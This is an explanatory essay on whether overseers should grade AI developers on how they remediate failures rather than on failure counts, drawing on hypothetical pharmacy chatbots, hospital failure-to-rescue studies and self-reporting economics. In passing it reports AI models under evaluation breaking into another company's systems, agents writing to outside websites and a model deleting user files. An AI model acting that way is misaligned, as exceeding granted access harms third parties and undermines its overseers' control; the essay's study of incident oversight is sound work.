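# Grading AI developers on how they fix failures rather than on how many they have

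## What it means to grade a response to failure

Overseers can judge an artificial intelligence (AI) developer by how often its systems fail. They can also judge it by how it responds to each failure: how fast it acted, whether it found the cause, whether the failure came back, and whether it told the truth. How much weight, if any, overseers should give the response is an open question.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each supply pharmacies with a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. On the same day, both chatbots tell a parent to give a child the adult dose of a fever syrup. Alder switches off dosage answers within hours, warns the pharmacies, works out why the chatbot went wrong, changes the system and publishes an account of what happened. Birch blocks the one answer about that syrup and tells nobody. Each developer has a failure count of one, where a failure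 count is the number of known incidents that an overseer attributes to a developer in a given period. Birch's count may even be zero, because it didn't report the incident. Should an overseer score the two developers differently?

One reason to say yes is that Birch's chatbot probably still gives adult doses for other children's medicines, so its customers face a continuing risk that Alder's do not. Another is the view that, because some wrongdoing is unavoidable, being responsible includes responding properly to the harm one has done. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) draws on moral philosophers such as P. F. Strawson and T. M. Scanlon for this view. An overseer who says no can reply that both chatbots put a child at the same risk, and that a company may become good at fixing failures because it has so many to fix.

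OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, handled two failures very differently in 2026. After models under evaluation got into another company's systems, OpenAI published a full technical incident report and had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, help validate its understanding of events. In September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed a different episode, in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. By then outside researchers had already published their own reconstruction, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks. A simple count of failures would treat the two episodes as the same. The comparison is loose, though,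 because the first event was more severe and had a victim outside the company, which presumably made it harder to stay silent.

### Failures, flaws and incidents

A failure occurs when an AI system, or the organisation running it, does something the system's developer should have prevented. An incident is a failure that caused or could have caused harm, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a condition in the system that makes failure possible, and it can exist for months before a failure occurs.

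*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes flaws from incidents most carefully. A hazard is something about the system itself, such as a dangerous ability, that makes harm possible. It becomes a situation once it is exposed to an environment where it could do harm. Hazards and situations are both flaws, which the paper calls "issues", because they are states of affairs, whereas near misses and harm events are incidents because they happen at a particular time.

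Alder's chatbot illustrates all four. It answers questions by looking up each product's leaflet, and a software update has removed the database field that marks whether a leaflet is for adults or children. While the update is on a test server, the missing field is a hazard. On Monday the update goes live and the hazard becomes a situation. On Tuesday a father asks about the syrup and gets the adult dose, but the pharmacist at the counter corrects the mistake, which makes it a near miss. If he had given his daughter that dose and she had fallen ill, it would have been a harm event.

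People notice an incident because it caused harm or nearly did, but they find a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone only if they look for it, for instance by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave). If Alder had found the missing field on Monday night and restored it before any parent asked, it would have responded well to a flaw that no incident count would include. Near misses also give a grader far more cases to examine than harmful incidents do. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI.

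Definitions of an AI incident vary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare those in use and find that some, including the EU AI Act's "serious incident", require actual harm, while others also include near harm. The father's near miss would therefore count under only some of them. The meaning of "hazard" also varies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI news that defines a hazard as a credible risk that has not yet done harm. The monitor lists the case in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an incident, because users lost data, and the one in its *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) as a hazard. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If twelve parents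 got adult doses before anyone noticed, Alder's count for the week could be one or twelve.

### The stages of remediation

Remediation is everything a developer does after a failure. It has seven stages: detecting, containing, notifying, diagnosing, correcting, checking and reporting.

Alder detects the failure at ten on Tuesday morning, when the pharmacist rings its support line. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets AI laws in California and the EU, lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the possible channels for detection. Automated monitoring alone would miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than monitors had reported 38.3% of them.

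By noon Alder has turned off all dosage answers and put up a message telling customers to ask the pharmacist. This is containment, which means stopping the harm from continuing. It can be quick because the developer doesn't need to know the cause. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists some of the options for applications built on language models, such as disabling a vulnerable interface, rolling back to an earlier model, or filtering questions and answers.

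In the afternoon Alder notifies every pharmacy, searches its logs for other parents who received an adult dose, finds eleven and has the pharmacies phone them. It also notifies the regulator if the law requires it. Alder still does not know the cause, which is a reason to set reporting deadlines carefully. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a deadline which assumes a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would have to meet such deadlines. Its warning still applies to Alder, which could have reported what had happened on Tuesday but would have had to guess at the cause.

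Alder's engineers take until Friday to diagnose the failure. A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and would prevent others like it. "The chatbot read the wrong leaflet" describes the failure but doesn't identify its root cause. The engineers find the missing database field and trace it to a release process that had tested the update only on adult medicines.

If Alder blocked the bad answer about the fever syrup, it would be making a correction, which repairs only the particular instance that failed. Birch stopped there. Alder would be taking corrective action, which removes the cause so that the failure does not return, if it restored the field and refused to release any update that fails a test on children's medicines. This distinction is harder to apply when the fault lies in the model itself. Ordinary software usually needs a patch, but a language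 model may need retraining or new instructions, and Wei and Heim note that AI safety incidents are probabilistic and not easily addressed at the level of the model. A developer may be able to make such a failure rarer but not rule it out.

So after each of its next two updates, Alder asks the chatbot 500 questions about children's medicines and reads a sample of live conversations. This is an effectiveness check, a later test of whether the corrective action worked. Finally, Alder publishes a postmortem, a written account of the failure, its causes and the changes made. OpenAI has now set itself targets for this last stage, under a voluntary procedure described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It aims to publicly report a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve, with longer for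 complex cases that involve third parties.

Real responses don't always follow this sequence. Notification can come before containment, and during diagnosis a team may find something it still needs to contain. Organisations also divide the work differently. NIST, the US standards institute, groups cybersecurity incident handling into detecting, responding and recovering, and treats preparation separately. OpenAI describes triage, containment, a search for the root cause, longer-term solutions and external reporting, plus a retrospective "if needed". Its public description includes no later test of whether the longer-term solutions worked, though the internal plan behind it may. Some failures have hardly any routine to grade against. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that misalignment incidents, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions, lack clear pathways for detection,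 attribution or remediation.

### What a grade would measure

Four measures cover most of what an overseer would want to know about a response. Time to fix runs from a stated starting event to a stated end point of remediation, and should show how long people stayed exposed. Whether the developer found the root cause should show whether it understands its system well enough to prevent another failure of the same kind. Recurrence is a new failure from a cause the developer said it had fixed or should have fixed, and should show whether the corrective action worked. Honesty should show whether others can rely on the developer's figures for the other three measures.

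For most past failures, an outsider could not compute any of these measures. Richards and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports, which held 962 incidents in March 2025. Only 48 had any report tagged as a response, and 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not meet the database's definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers, or a quotation a journalist had obtained from the company. In the few genuine responses, such as Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, the company promised to improve but did not explain what it had learnt or would do differently. Editors began tagging only in 2023, and the press sees little of what developers do internally, so these figures reflect the public record more than the quality of repair. A grader would have to get most of the evidence from the developer.

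### Who grades, and what a grade is for

Graders differ in what evidence they can ask for and what they can do with it. A regulator can demand documents, and can respond to a poor grade with a fine, closer scrutiny or a refusal to let a system go on sale. An independent rater has no such powers, but its grades can affect a developer's reputation. Insurers already have a use for incident data in estimating risk, and could charge Birch more than Alder for the same cover. The pharmacies, as customers, can decline to renew a contract.

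The higher the stakes of a grade, the less a developer will want to supply the evidence for it. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with assigning accountability for them, because the two goals require opposite designs. US aviation separates them. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports from aviation workers, and the regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use those reports in enforcement. A grade that carries penalties is a form of accountability, which suggests that a regulator who wants to grade responses will need some power to compel disclosure. US law provides that power only in some cases. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover the misalignment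 events OpenAI had disclosed.

### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

People who want overseers to consider how a developer responds to failure may have any of three schemes in mind. An overseer could replace the failure count with a grade for the response. It could keep the count and add measures of the response. Or it could hold the developer liable for the failure and let the response affect only the size of the penalty.

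The choice can reverse a ranking. Imagine that the developers Alder and Birch have the same exposure over a year (the amount of use or testing in which a failure could have occurred). Alder has twelve failures and handles them all well, while Birch has three and handles them badly. An overseer scores Alder 40 out of 100 for prevention and 90 for response, and scores Birch 80 and 20. For the penalty scheme, assume a fine of $100,000 per failure, with 40% off for a good response.

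| Scheme | Alder | Birch | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response replaces the count | 90 | 20 | Alder |
| Response added, with a quarter of the weight | 52.5 | 65 | Birch |
| Response added, with half of the weight | 65 | 50 | Alder |
| Response only reduces the penalty | $720,000 | $300,000 | Birch |

Replacing failure counts with response grades is the most radical of the schemes. It removes any direct penalty for failing often, and it can't grade a developer with no known failures, who has no response to assess. Adding response grades to the failure counts avoids the first problem but makes the ranking depend heavily on how much weight the response gets. With these numbers, the ranking flips once the response carries more than about 36% of the total, and an overseer can't work out from the scores alone whether the weight should be above or below that threshold.

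Using the response only to set the penalty is the most cautious scheme. Alder pays less per failure than Birch but more in total, so developers still have a good reason to fail less often. The scheme is also narrow, because it needs an overseer who can reduce penalties, which rules out raters and most customers, and it applies only to failures that incur a penalty. The father's near miss at the pharmacy counter might well incur none, and then Birch would lose nothing by staying silent about its own near miss.

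## What failure counts show and what they hide

How much weight a response grade deserves depends partly on how good the alternative is. A failure count includes only the failures that somebody noticed and then reported, so it is the product of four quantities:

count = exposure × failure rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Exposure might be the number of conversations a chatbot has in a year, and the failure rate would then be failures per conversation. The chance of detection is the share of failures that anyone notices. The chance of reporting is the share of noticed failures that reach whoever keeps the count. An overseer mostly wants to know the failure rate, but a developer that looks harder for failures or reports them more openly will raise its count without failing more often.

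### A worse developer with a better count

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two suppliers of pharmacy chatbots, each handle ten million conversations in a year.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 3 |
| Failures in the year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share detected | 90% | 30% |
| Share of detected failures reported | 90% | 50% |
| Failure count | 810 | 450 |

Birch fails three times as often as Alder, but its failure count is little more than half of Alder's because the count includes only 15% of Birch's failures, compared with 81% of Alder's. At those rates, Birch could have up to 5,400 failures a year before its count exceeded Alder's.

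Counts can also mislead about whether a developer is improving. If Birch hired a new head of safety who halved its failure rate and brought its detection and reporting up to Alder's level, its failures would fall from 3,000 to 1,500, but its count would rise from 450 to 1,215. An overseer who watched only the count would think Birch had become almost three times worse.

The formula simplifies by using one average chance of detection, although a wrong dose that puts a child in hospital is much more likely to come to light than one a pharmacist corrects at the counter. Customers, journalists and outside researchers also find failures, which limits how far a developer can lower its count by not looking for them or not reporting them.

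An overseer who knew the chances of detection and reporting could correct for them. Dividing Birch's 450 by 15% gives the true figure of 3,000. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has estimated both chances for hospitals. Its staff identified harm events by examining the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then surveyed the hospitals about 266 of those events. The hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of the 266, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had definitely captured, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five.

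If hospitals captured about half of the reportable events and reported a third of those, a regulator's count would include roughly one in six. That is only a rough guess because it is based on fifteen events. In 2012, HHS OIG found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. A hospital that went from capturing 14% of events to capturing 51% would count 3.6 times as many, even if the amount of harm to its patients stayed the same.

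An auditor could do the same for AI by reading a random sample of a chatbot's conversations and checking which of the failures in the sample appear in the developer's log. But at Alder's failure rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about ten failures, so the auditor would need software to do most of the reading.

### What AI incident tallies can compare

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by a Stanford University institute. Any of the four factors could have produced this 55% increase, so it does not show that AI systems became less safe. Use of AI has grown, and if it doubled while detection and reporting stayed the same, the failure rate fell by about 22%. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* sets the incident totals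 beside the Index's adoption figures, including generative AI's spread to 53% of the population within three years. But those figures count the people and firms using AI, not how much they use it, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who runs AI agents all day.

The total also depends heavily on who is counting. Human editors vet each entry in the AI Incident Database, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It logged 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average of 326 a month works out to about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the database's total for 2025. Both counts are rising, so the growth is unlikely to come from one team's editorial habits. But both rely on journalists, so more press interest in AI failures would also raise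 both.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey also surveyed businesses, which gives figures that don't depend on press coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that failures became more frequent in organisations that already had them, perhaps because those organisations were using AI more or had begun to keep better records.

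Comparing developers is even harder, because incident counts don't account for how much each developer's systems are used. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's reports, has an undated breakdown by alleged developer. Among incidents since 2015 that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. Both companies also have enormous numbers of users, and OpenAI's incidents rose sharply in 2023, just after it launched ChatGPT. A developer with 14% of incidents and 40% of all use would have far fewer incidents per use than one with 5% of incidents and 2% of use.

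The developer is unknown for almost half of the incidents, so a public tally also depends on a fifth factor, the chance that a report identifies whose system failed. That chance varies with the product. When xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, every screenshot showed its name. Fraudsters used AI tools to build convincing fake websites of the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics that August, but nothing on the sites told shoppers which tools they were. Stanford HAI describes both as incidents of 2025. A developer with a well-known chatbot will therefore have more incidents attributed to it than one whose models run unseen inside other companies' products.

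Weighting incidents by severity would help if people agreed on severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Statisticians usually call this level "fair". Ten incidents is a small sample, and the reviewers had only the database's reports, but most outside graders would have no more information.

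The tallies can still show that a kind of failure exists and help identify cases to investigate. An overseer could also use a tally to track one type of harm within one database, if its editors' methods stayed the same. But no public tally can support ranking developers by how often their systems fail.

### Hospitals that look harder find more

A hospital can record more cases of a complication because it looks harder for them, an effect called surveillance bias. Some patients develop blood clots in the veins or lungs after an operation, and US authorities publish each hospital's clot rate as a measure of quality. Doctors find many of these clots with scans. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) used Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals to compare how often hospitals scanned with how many clots they recorded. The quarter of hospitals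 that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

Another explanation is that some hospitals scan more because their patients are more prone to clots. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk and found that the hospitals that scored best on size and accreditation recorded more clots than those that scored worst (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8), even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%). This was another sign that the measure was misleading. Critics replied that billing data were too crude for such an adjustment, so Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated the analysis using detailed clinical records from 208 hospitals. The effect shrank but did not disappear.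 Clot rates rose from 1.13% in the hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% in those that scanned most, and no other hospital characteristic they examined was significantly associated with the rate.

In fiscal year 2015 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began cutting payments to the hospitals with the worst records on infections, clots and other conditions that patients acquire in hospital. It penalised 721 of 3,284 hospitals. Researchers then gave each hospital a quality score from 0 to 8 based on its volume of patients, accreditations and advanced services. Medicare had penalised 67% of the hospitals with the top score (37 of 55) and 13% of those with the bottom score (53 of 422). Yet hospitals with higher scores did better on nine of ten other published measures of care.

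Surveillance bias is probably only part of the reason. Medicare also penalised 33% of the hospitals with the most complex patients, compared with 12% of those with the least complex, and sicker patients suffer more complications. The penalties do not seem to have made care safer. *CMS penalty program not linked to hospital safety improvements* (Mathias, 2019) summarises an analysis of 15.4 million Medicare patients that found no significant change in hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths associated with the penalties.

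An AI developer that reads more of its transcripts tends to find more failures, just as a hospital that orders more scans tends to find more disease. Anthropic, for instance, found more incidents when it widened a search of its own transcripts, so a penalty per incident would have punished it for the extra work.

### Failure to rescue

Surgical researchers have a measure that separates how often things go wrong from how well a hospital responds when they do. They call it failure to rescue, meaning the death of a patient after a complication. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues proposed it in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery* (1992). They studied 5,972 Medicare patients who had a routine gallbladder or prostate operation, and calculated three rates:

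- death rate = deaths ÷ all patients
- complication rate = patients with a complication ÷ all patients
- failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with a complication ÷ patients with a complication

If 1,000 people have an operation, 200 develop a complication and 20 of those die, the complication rate is 20% and the failure-to-rescue rate is 10%. Silber's team found that complications depended mainly on the patients, while failure to rescue depended more on the hospital and less on how ill patients were when they arrived. One reason, according to the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of care, is that everyone in the calculation already has a complication, so an error in judging how sick patients were to begin with matters less.

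The two rates can also rank hospitals differently. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Evaluation of the Complication Rate as a Measure of Quality of Care*, ranked 57 hospitals on the results of 16,673 heart-bypass operations. They measured how well the rankings agreed with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 between the rankings for complications and deaths, and −0.22 between those for complications and failure to rescue, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They advised against using complication rates to judge the quality of bypass surgery until someone understood why the rankings differed.

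The clearest evidence comes from 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007, in hospitals that contributed to an American College of Surgeons database. Researchers sorted the hospitals into five groups by death rate, after adjusting for patients' risk. The groups with the highest and lowest death rates compare as follows.

| | Hospitals with most deaths | Hospitals with fewest deaths |
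|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Patients with any complication | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| Patients with a major complication | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 21.4% | 12.5% |

An overseer counting complications would have rated the two groups about equal, or the deadlier one slightly better. The groups differed much more in how often patients died after a complication. Multiplying the last two rows shows that about 3.9% of all patients in the deadlier group died after a major complication, against 2.0% in the safer one. Matching the safer hospitals' rate of major complications alone would have lowered the deadlier group's figure only to 3.5%, while matching their rescue rate alone would have lowered it to 2.3%. Ghaferi and colleagues found much the same across six major operations. The worst hospitals had a complication rate of 36.4% and the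 best 32.7%, but their failure-to-rescue rates were 16.7% and 6.8%.

Researchers who sort hospitals by deaths and then compare deaths after complications will find some gap by luck alone, because an unlucky run of deaths puts a hospital in the worst group and also raises its death rate after complications. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, guarded against this with a model that pulls the estimates for hospitals with few cases towards the average. They studied 61 Swiss hospitals over five years and adjusted for age, other illnesses, type of operation and other factors. The odds of dying after a complication were still 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best.

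Differences between hospitals explained only 3.4% of the variation in who died, because a patient's age and illness matter far more than the hospital does. But a small effect on each of 39,360 patients adds up. Schwappach and colleagues estimate that 1,045 deaths, about one in seven, were potentially due to worse-than-average hospital performance, and that two hospitals accounted for 39% of those 1,045. The measure was much less reliable for ranking all 61 hospitals. It classified 14 as worse than expected, five as better and 42 as ordinary, but only 32 kept the same classification under all three models the researchers tried.

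Handling an incident at an AI developer closely resembles rescuing a hospital patient from a complication. Tokareva and Romano (2025), in *Failure to Rescue*, describe three points at which rescue breaks down: staff do not recognise the complication, do not relay it to somebody who can act, or do not react in time. They give the example of a woman who has trouble breathing two days after a hysterectomy, but her team does not test for a clot in her lungs until it is too late. Hospitals with better rescue rates tend to have more nurses per patient, specialist intensive care and emergency teams that staff can call to a bedside. For an AI developer, the matching stages would be detection, notification and containment.

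One problem with failure to rescue is surveillance bias. Suppose two hospitals each have 40 deaths after complications. One records 200 complications, for a rate of 20%. The other scans more and finds 100 extra mild cases, which lowers its rate to 13% even though just as many patients died. Surveillance bias cannot explain the American College of Surgeons result, because the safer hospitals recorded slightly fewer major complications than the deadlier ones. But it is a risk wherever an institution controls the denominator of its own rate, as an AI developer usually would.

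The measure also depends on when and where deaths are counted. Medicare's first version counted only deaths in hospital, so a death after transfer to another facility did not count against the hospital, and hospitals differ in how early they transfer patients. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital IQR Program* (2024) describes the replacement, which counts deaths within thirty days wherever they occur. Medicare has adopted it for payment decisions in fiscal year 2027, more than three decades after Silber's proposal.

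### From hospitals to AI developers

Hospital research on failure to rescue (death after a complication) is the strongest available evidence that institutions with similar failure counts can differ in how well they respond to failures. It covers tens of thousands of cases in more than one country, and deaths are hard to hide or dispute. But it does not show that overseers of AI can stop using failure counts.

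An AI developer's failure rate is much better evidence about the developer than a complication rate is about a hospital. Complication rates depend heavily on how old and ill the patients already were, which surgeons don't choose, whereas a developer chooses how to train its model, what to test and when to release it. Alder, for instance, had tested its update only on adult medicines. Failure rates do depend partly on how a system is used, since a chatbot that answers questions about medicines has more chances to do harm than one that writes birthday poems, and some systems attract more attackers. An overseer can allow for these differences without excusing a developer's other failures.

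Rescue is also only part of remediation. A hospital that saves a patient from a clot has contained the harm to that patient, but the failure-to-rescue rate doesn't measure whether the hospital changed anything for later patients. The hospital studies support grading developers on how quickly they notice a failure and limit the damage. They offer no evidence on whether grades for finding causes or preventing repeats would separate good developers from bad ones.

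Too few cases would also be a problem. The Swiss study left out any hospital with fewer than 100 cases, and still could not classify almost half of the rest consistently. The AI Incident Database added only 362 incidents in 2025 across all developers worldwide, and if the older pattern holds, nearly half of those have no known developer. AI failures also come in clusters. Twelve wrong doses caused by one missing database field are closer to one test of Alder's response than to twelve. An overseer who wanted a failure-to-rescue rate for AI would need developers' internal logs, including near misses, and would have to decide what counts as the equivalent of a death.

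One objection to grading developers on their response is that a company may be good at fixing failures only because it has so many. Tokareva and Romano suggest that practice may be why some hospitals with many complications are good at rescue, while some with few are bad at it. If that holds for AI, a good response grade partly results from past failures, and a developer with a short and clean record might do badly in its first emergency. Resources could matter too. Commonwealth Fund's *Failure to Rescue in Safety-Net Hospitals* reports that US hospitals with a heavy load of safety-net patients, many of them poor or uninsured, were more likely to fail at rescue, even after researchers adjusted for clinical resources and patient demographics. An AI company with three engineers may respond slowly for reasons that have little to do with how much it cares. Those reasons don't make its users any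 safer, so its grade should still be low, but the remedy may be help instead of a fine.

### When a count is hard to excuse

To give a reliable failure rate, a count must include nearly every failure, and the number of opportunities to fail must be known. Airline crash counts meet both conditions because a passenger jet crash is almost impossible to overlook or conceal, and aviation authorities know how many flights each airline operates. Dividing an airline's crashes by its flights therefore gives its crash rate almost directly.

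Suppose comparable airlines average one fatal crash per five million flights, and one airline has three in a million. That airline can't explain the difference by saying it looks harder for failures than its rivals do. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because an airline of average safety would have only about a 1 in 870 chance of three or more crashes in a million flights. Passengers would be right to choose another airline, even if this one investigated its crashes honestly and fixed the causes quickly.

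A single crash would mean much less, because an average airline of that size would have at least one about 18% of the time. Hospital regulators have had the same problem with rare complications. In simulations that RevCycleIntelligence describes, hospitals of identical quality had very different chances of a poor score because they treated different numbers of patients. Severe harms are easy to count but usually rare, so it may take years to record enough of them to tell two developers apart.

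Some AI failures are close to the airline case. Serious collisions involving driverless taxis are hard to conceal, and operators know how far their cars have driven. If a software agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will eventually notice. In both cases, the overseer needs only the amount of use from the developer to turn a count into a rate. Bad medical advice is harder to count, because a parent may never learn that the dose was wrong, and misbehavior by an AI agent inside its developer's own offices is harder still.

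Severe harms can also help an overseer judge whether to trust a developer's count of minor ones. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1% of incidents involved major harm. If the share were as small for pharmacy chatbots, five children in hospital would imply at least 500 incidents. If Birch had logged only ten, the overseer would have good reason to think it was missing nearly all of its failures.

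## Whether rewarding repair weakens the incentive to prevent failure

If an overseer punishes every failure that a developer finds in its own system, the developer has a good reason not to look. People who favour credit for repair want to remove that reason. They argue that overseers cannot see most failures but developers can, that developers will reveal more failures if overseers treat the ones they report and repair leniently, and that earlier repair reduces harm. The worry is that leniency also gives developers less to lose from failure, so that they do less to prevent it.

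Overseers miss most of the less visible failures, such as wrong doses given in private chats. Leniency helps little when failures are conspicuous, because the overseer would have found out about them anyway.

Developers are better placed because they hold the logs, but searching them can be expensive and risky. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks to comply with pollution rules at its Texas plants. The monitoring produced between four and seven million readings. A company's findings may also be used as evidence against it if an employee discloses them or a court orders the company to hand them over. An AI developer that samples its chatbot's conversations takes the same risk. It can find its failures only if it decides that the search is worth the expense and risk.

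Earlier repair reduces harm while the cause is still active. If Birch's chatbot gives one wrong dose a day, repairing it after three days instead of sixty spares 57 families. The repair does nothing for the first three families, and some kinds of harm are irreversible.

Leniency may lead developers to report more failures, depending on how lenient the overseer is and what happens to developers that don't report them.

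### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient an enforcer can be towards people who report themselves without encouraging more of the harmful behaviour. Suppose the fine for a failure is $100,000 and the overseer catches 30% of the failures that developers don't report. A developer that stays silent will pay $30,000 per failure on average. If the overseer charges $29,000 for a self-reported failure, the developer saves an average of $1,000 by reporting, and still has almost as much reason to prevent failures as before.

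More generally, let *s* be the fine for a developer that the overseer catches, *p* the chance of catching it, and *r* the fine for a developer that reports. Then:

- the developer reports if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*
- the most it will spend to prevent one failure is *r* or *p* × *s*, whichever is smaller

Kaplow and Shavell proved in their basic model that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one with self-reporting that leaves people's behavior unchanged and costs less, because the enforcer no longer has to investigate those who come forward. But processing reports costs money, which is one reason they give for why drivers aren't asked to report their own illegal left turns. The most trivial near misses may not be worth reporting either.

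The result depends on setting the discount correctly. The table varies the fine for developers that report and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Fine for a developer that reports | Does it report? | Most it will spend to prevent one failure |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | No | $30,000 |
| $29,000 | Yes | $29,000 |
| $10,000 | Yes | $10,000 |
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing |

Suppose that a $25,000 test would prevent one failure. The developer pays for the test in the top two rows and skips it in the bottom two. If an overseer cuts the fine from $29,000 to $10,000, the developer stops paying for the test, and the overseer gets no additional reports because the developer was already reporting failures.

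Now suppose the overseer catches only 2% of unreported failures. Hiding a failure then costs a developer $2,000 on average, so nobody will report one if the fine for reporting is $29,000. Cutting that fine below $2,000 would bring in reports, but then no developer would pay for the $25,000 test. Leniency doesn't cause this, because a developer that stayed silent wouldn't have paid for the test either. The overseer has to catch more failures or raise the fine for hiding them. A fine of $1.5 million would bring the average cost of hiding a failure back to $30,000, though a small developer may not be able to pay it.

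The discount that makes reporting worthwhile is the full fine multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, or $70,000 in the original example. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that somebody who confesses should get a large reduction if the police don't yet have much evidence, and a small one if they do. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports a failure before any outsider has noticed deserves a large discount, while one that discloses it only after a journalist calls deserves very little.

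Developers also differ in how likely they are to get caught, so a single discount for reporting can't suit them all. Suppose the penalty for a detected failure is $100,000. Alder sells its chatbot under its own name and has a 60% chance of detection, while Birch's chatbot runs unseen inside other companies' apps and has a 10% chance. If reporting costs $29,000, Birch will stay silent, because silence costs it only $10,000 on average. Alder will report, but its expected cost for a failure falls from $60,000 to $29,000. Alder then has less reason to prevent failures, and the overseer gains only reports of failures it would probably have discovered anyway.

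All of this assumes that developers already know about their failures. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, add the cost of finding them. Suppose that a monitoring programme costs Birch $50,000 a year, that Birch has ten failures a year, and that the chance of detection is again 30%. Without monitoring, Birch expects to pay $300,000 in fines. Monitoring and reporting are cheaper only if the fine for each reported failure is below $25,000. To get Birch to monitor, the overseer therefore has to set the fine below $25,000 rather than just below $30,000, which weakens prevention a little. In Guerrero and Innes's model, some leniency of this kind is always worthwhile, because firms that monitor themselves catch accidents sooner and limit the damage.

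Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, explains why repair adds to the value of reporting. In his model, firms that don't report their violations clean up only when an enforcer catches them. If enforcers caught 30% of hidden faults, 70 of every 100 would stay unrepaired. If each of those caused another $50,000 of harm, getting developers to report and repair all 100 would avoid $3.5 million of harm.

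That estimate is probably too high, because developers repair some faults silently to keep their customers. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a regulator might well regard a silent repair as a success. In the pharmacy case, though, it would be only a partial success, since nobody would have phoned the eleven other parents to whom Alder's chatbot had quoted an adult dose.

### Release now, repair later

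The main objection to rewarding repair is that developers will release systems early and fix them afterwards. Suppose a developer called Birch can delay its next chatbot for a month of testing, which would cost $250,000 and prevent ten failures. If Birch must pay $29,000 for each failure it reports, the ten failures would cost it $290,000, so it runs the tests. But if the overseer lowers the charge to $10,000 because Birch makes repairs quickly, they would cost only $100,000, so Birch releases the chatbot untested and patches it as complaints arrive. Its response grade could be excellent even though ten families received bad advice that testing would have prevented.

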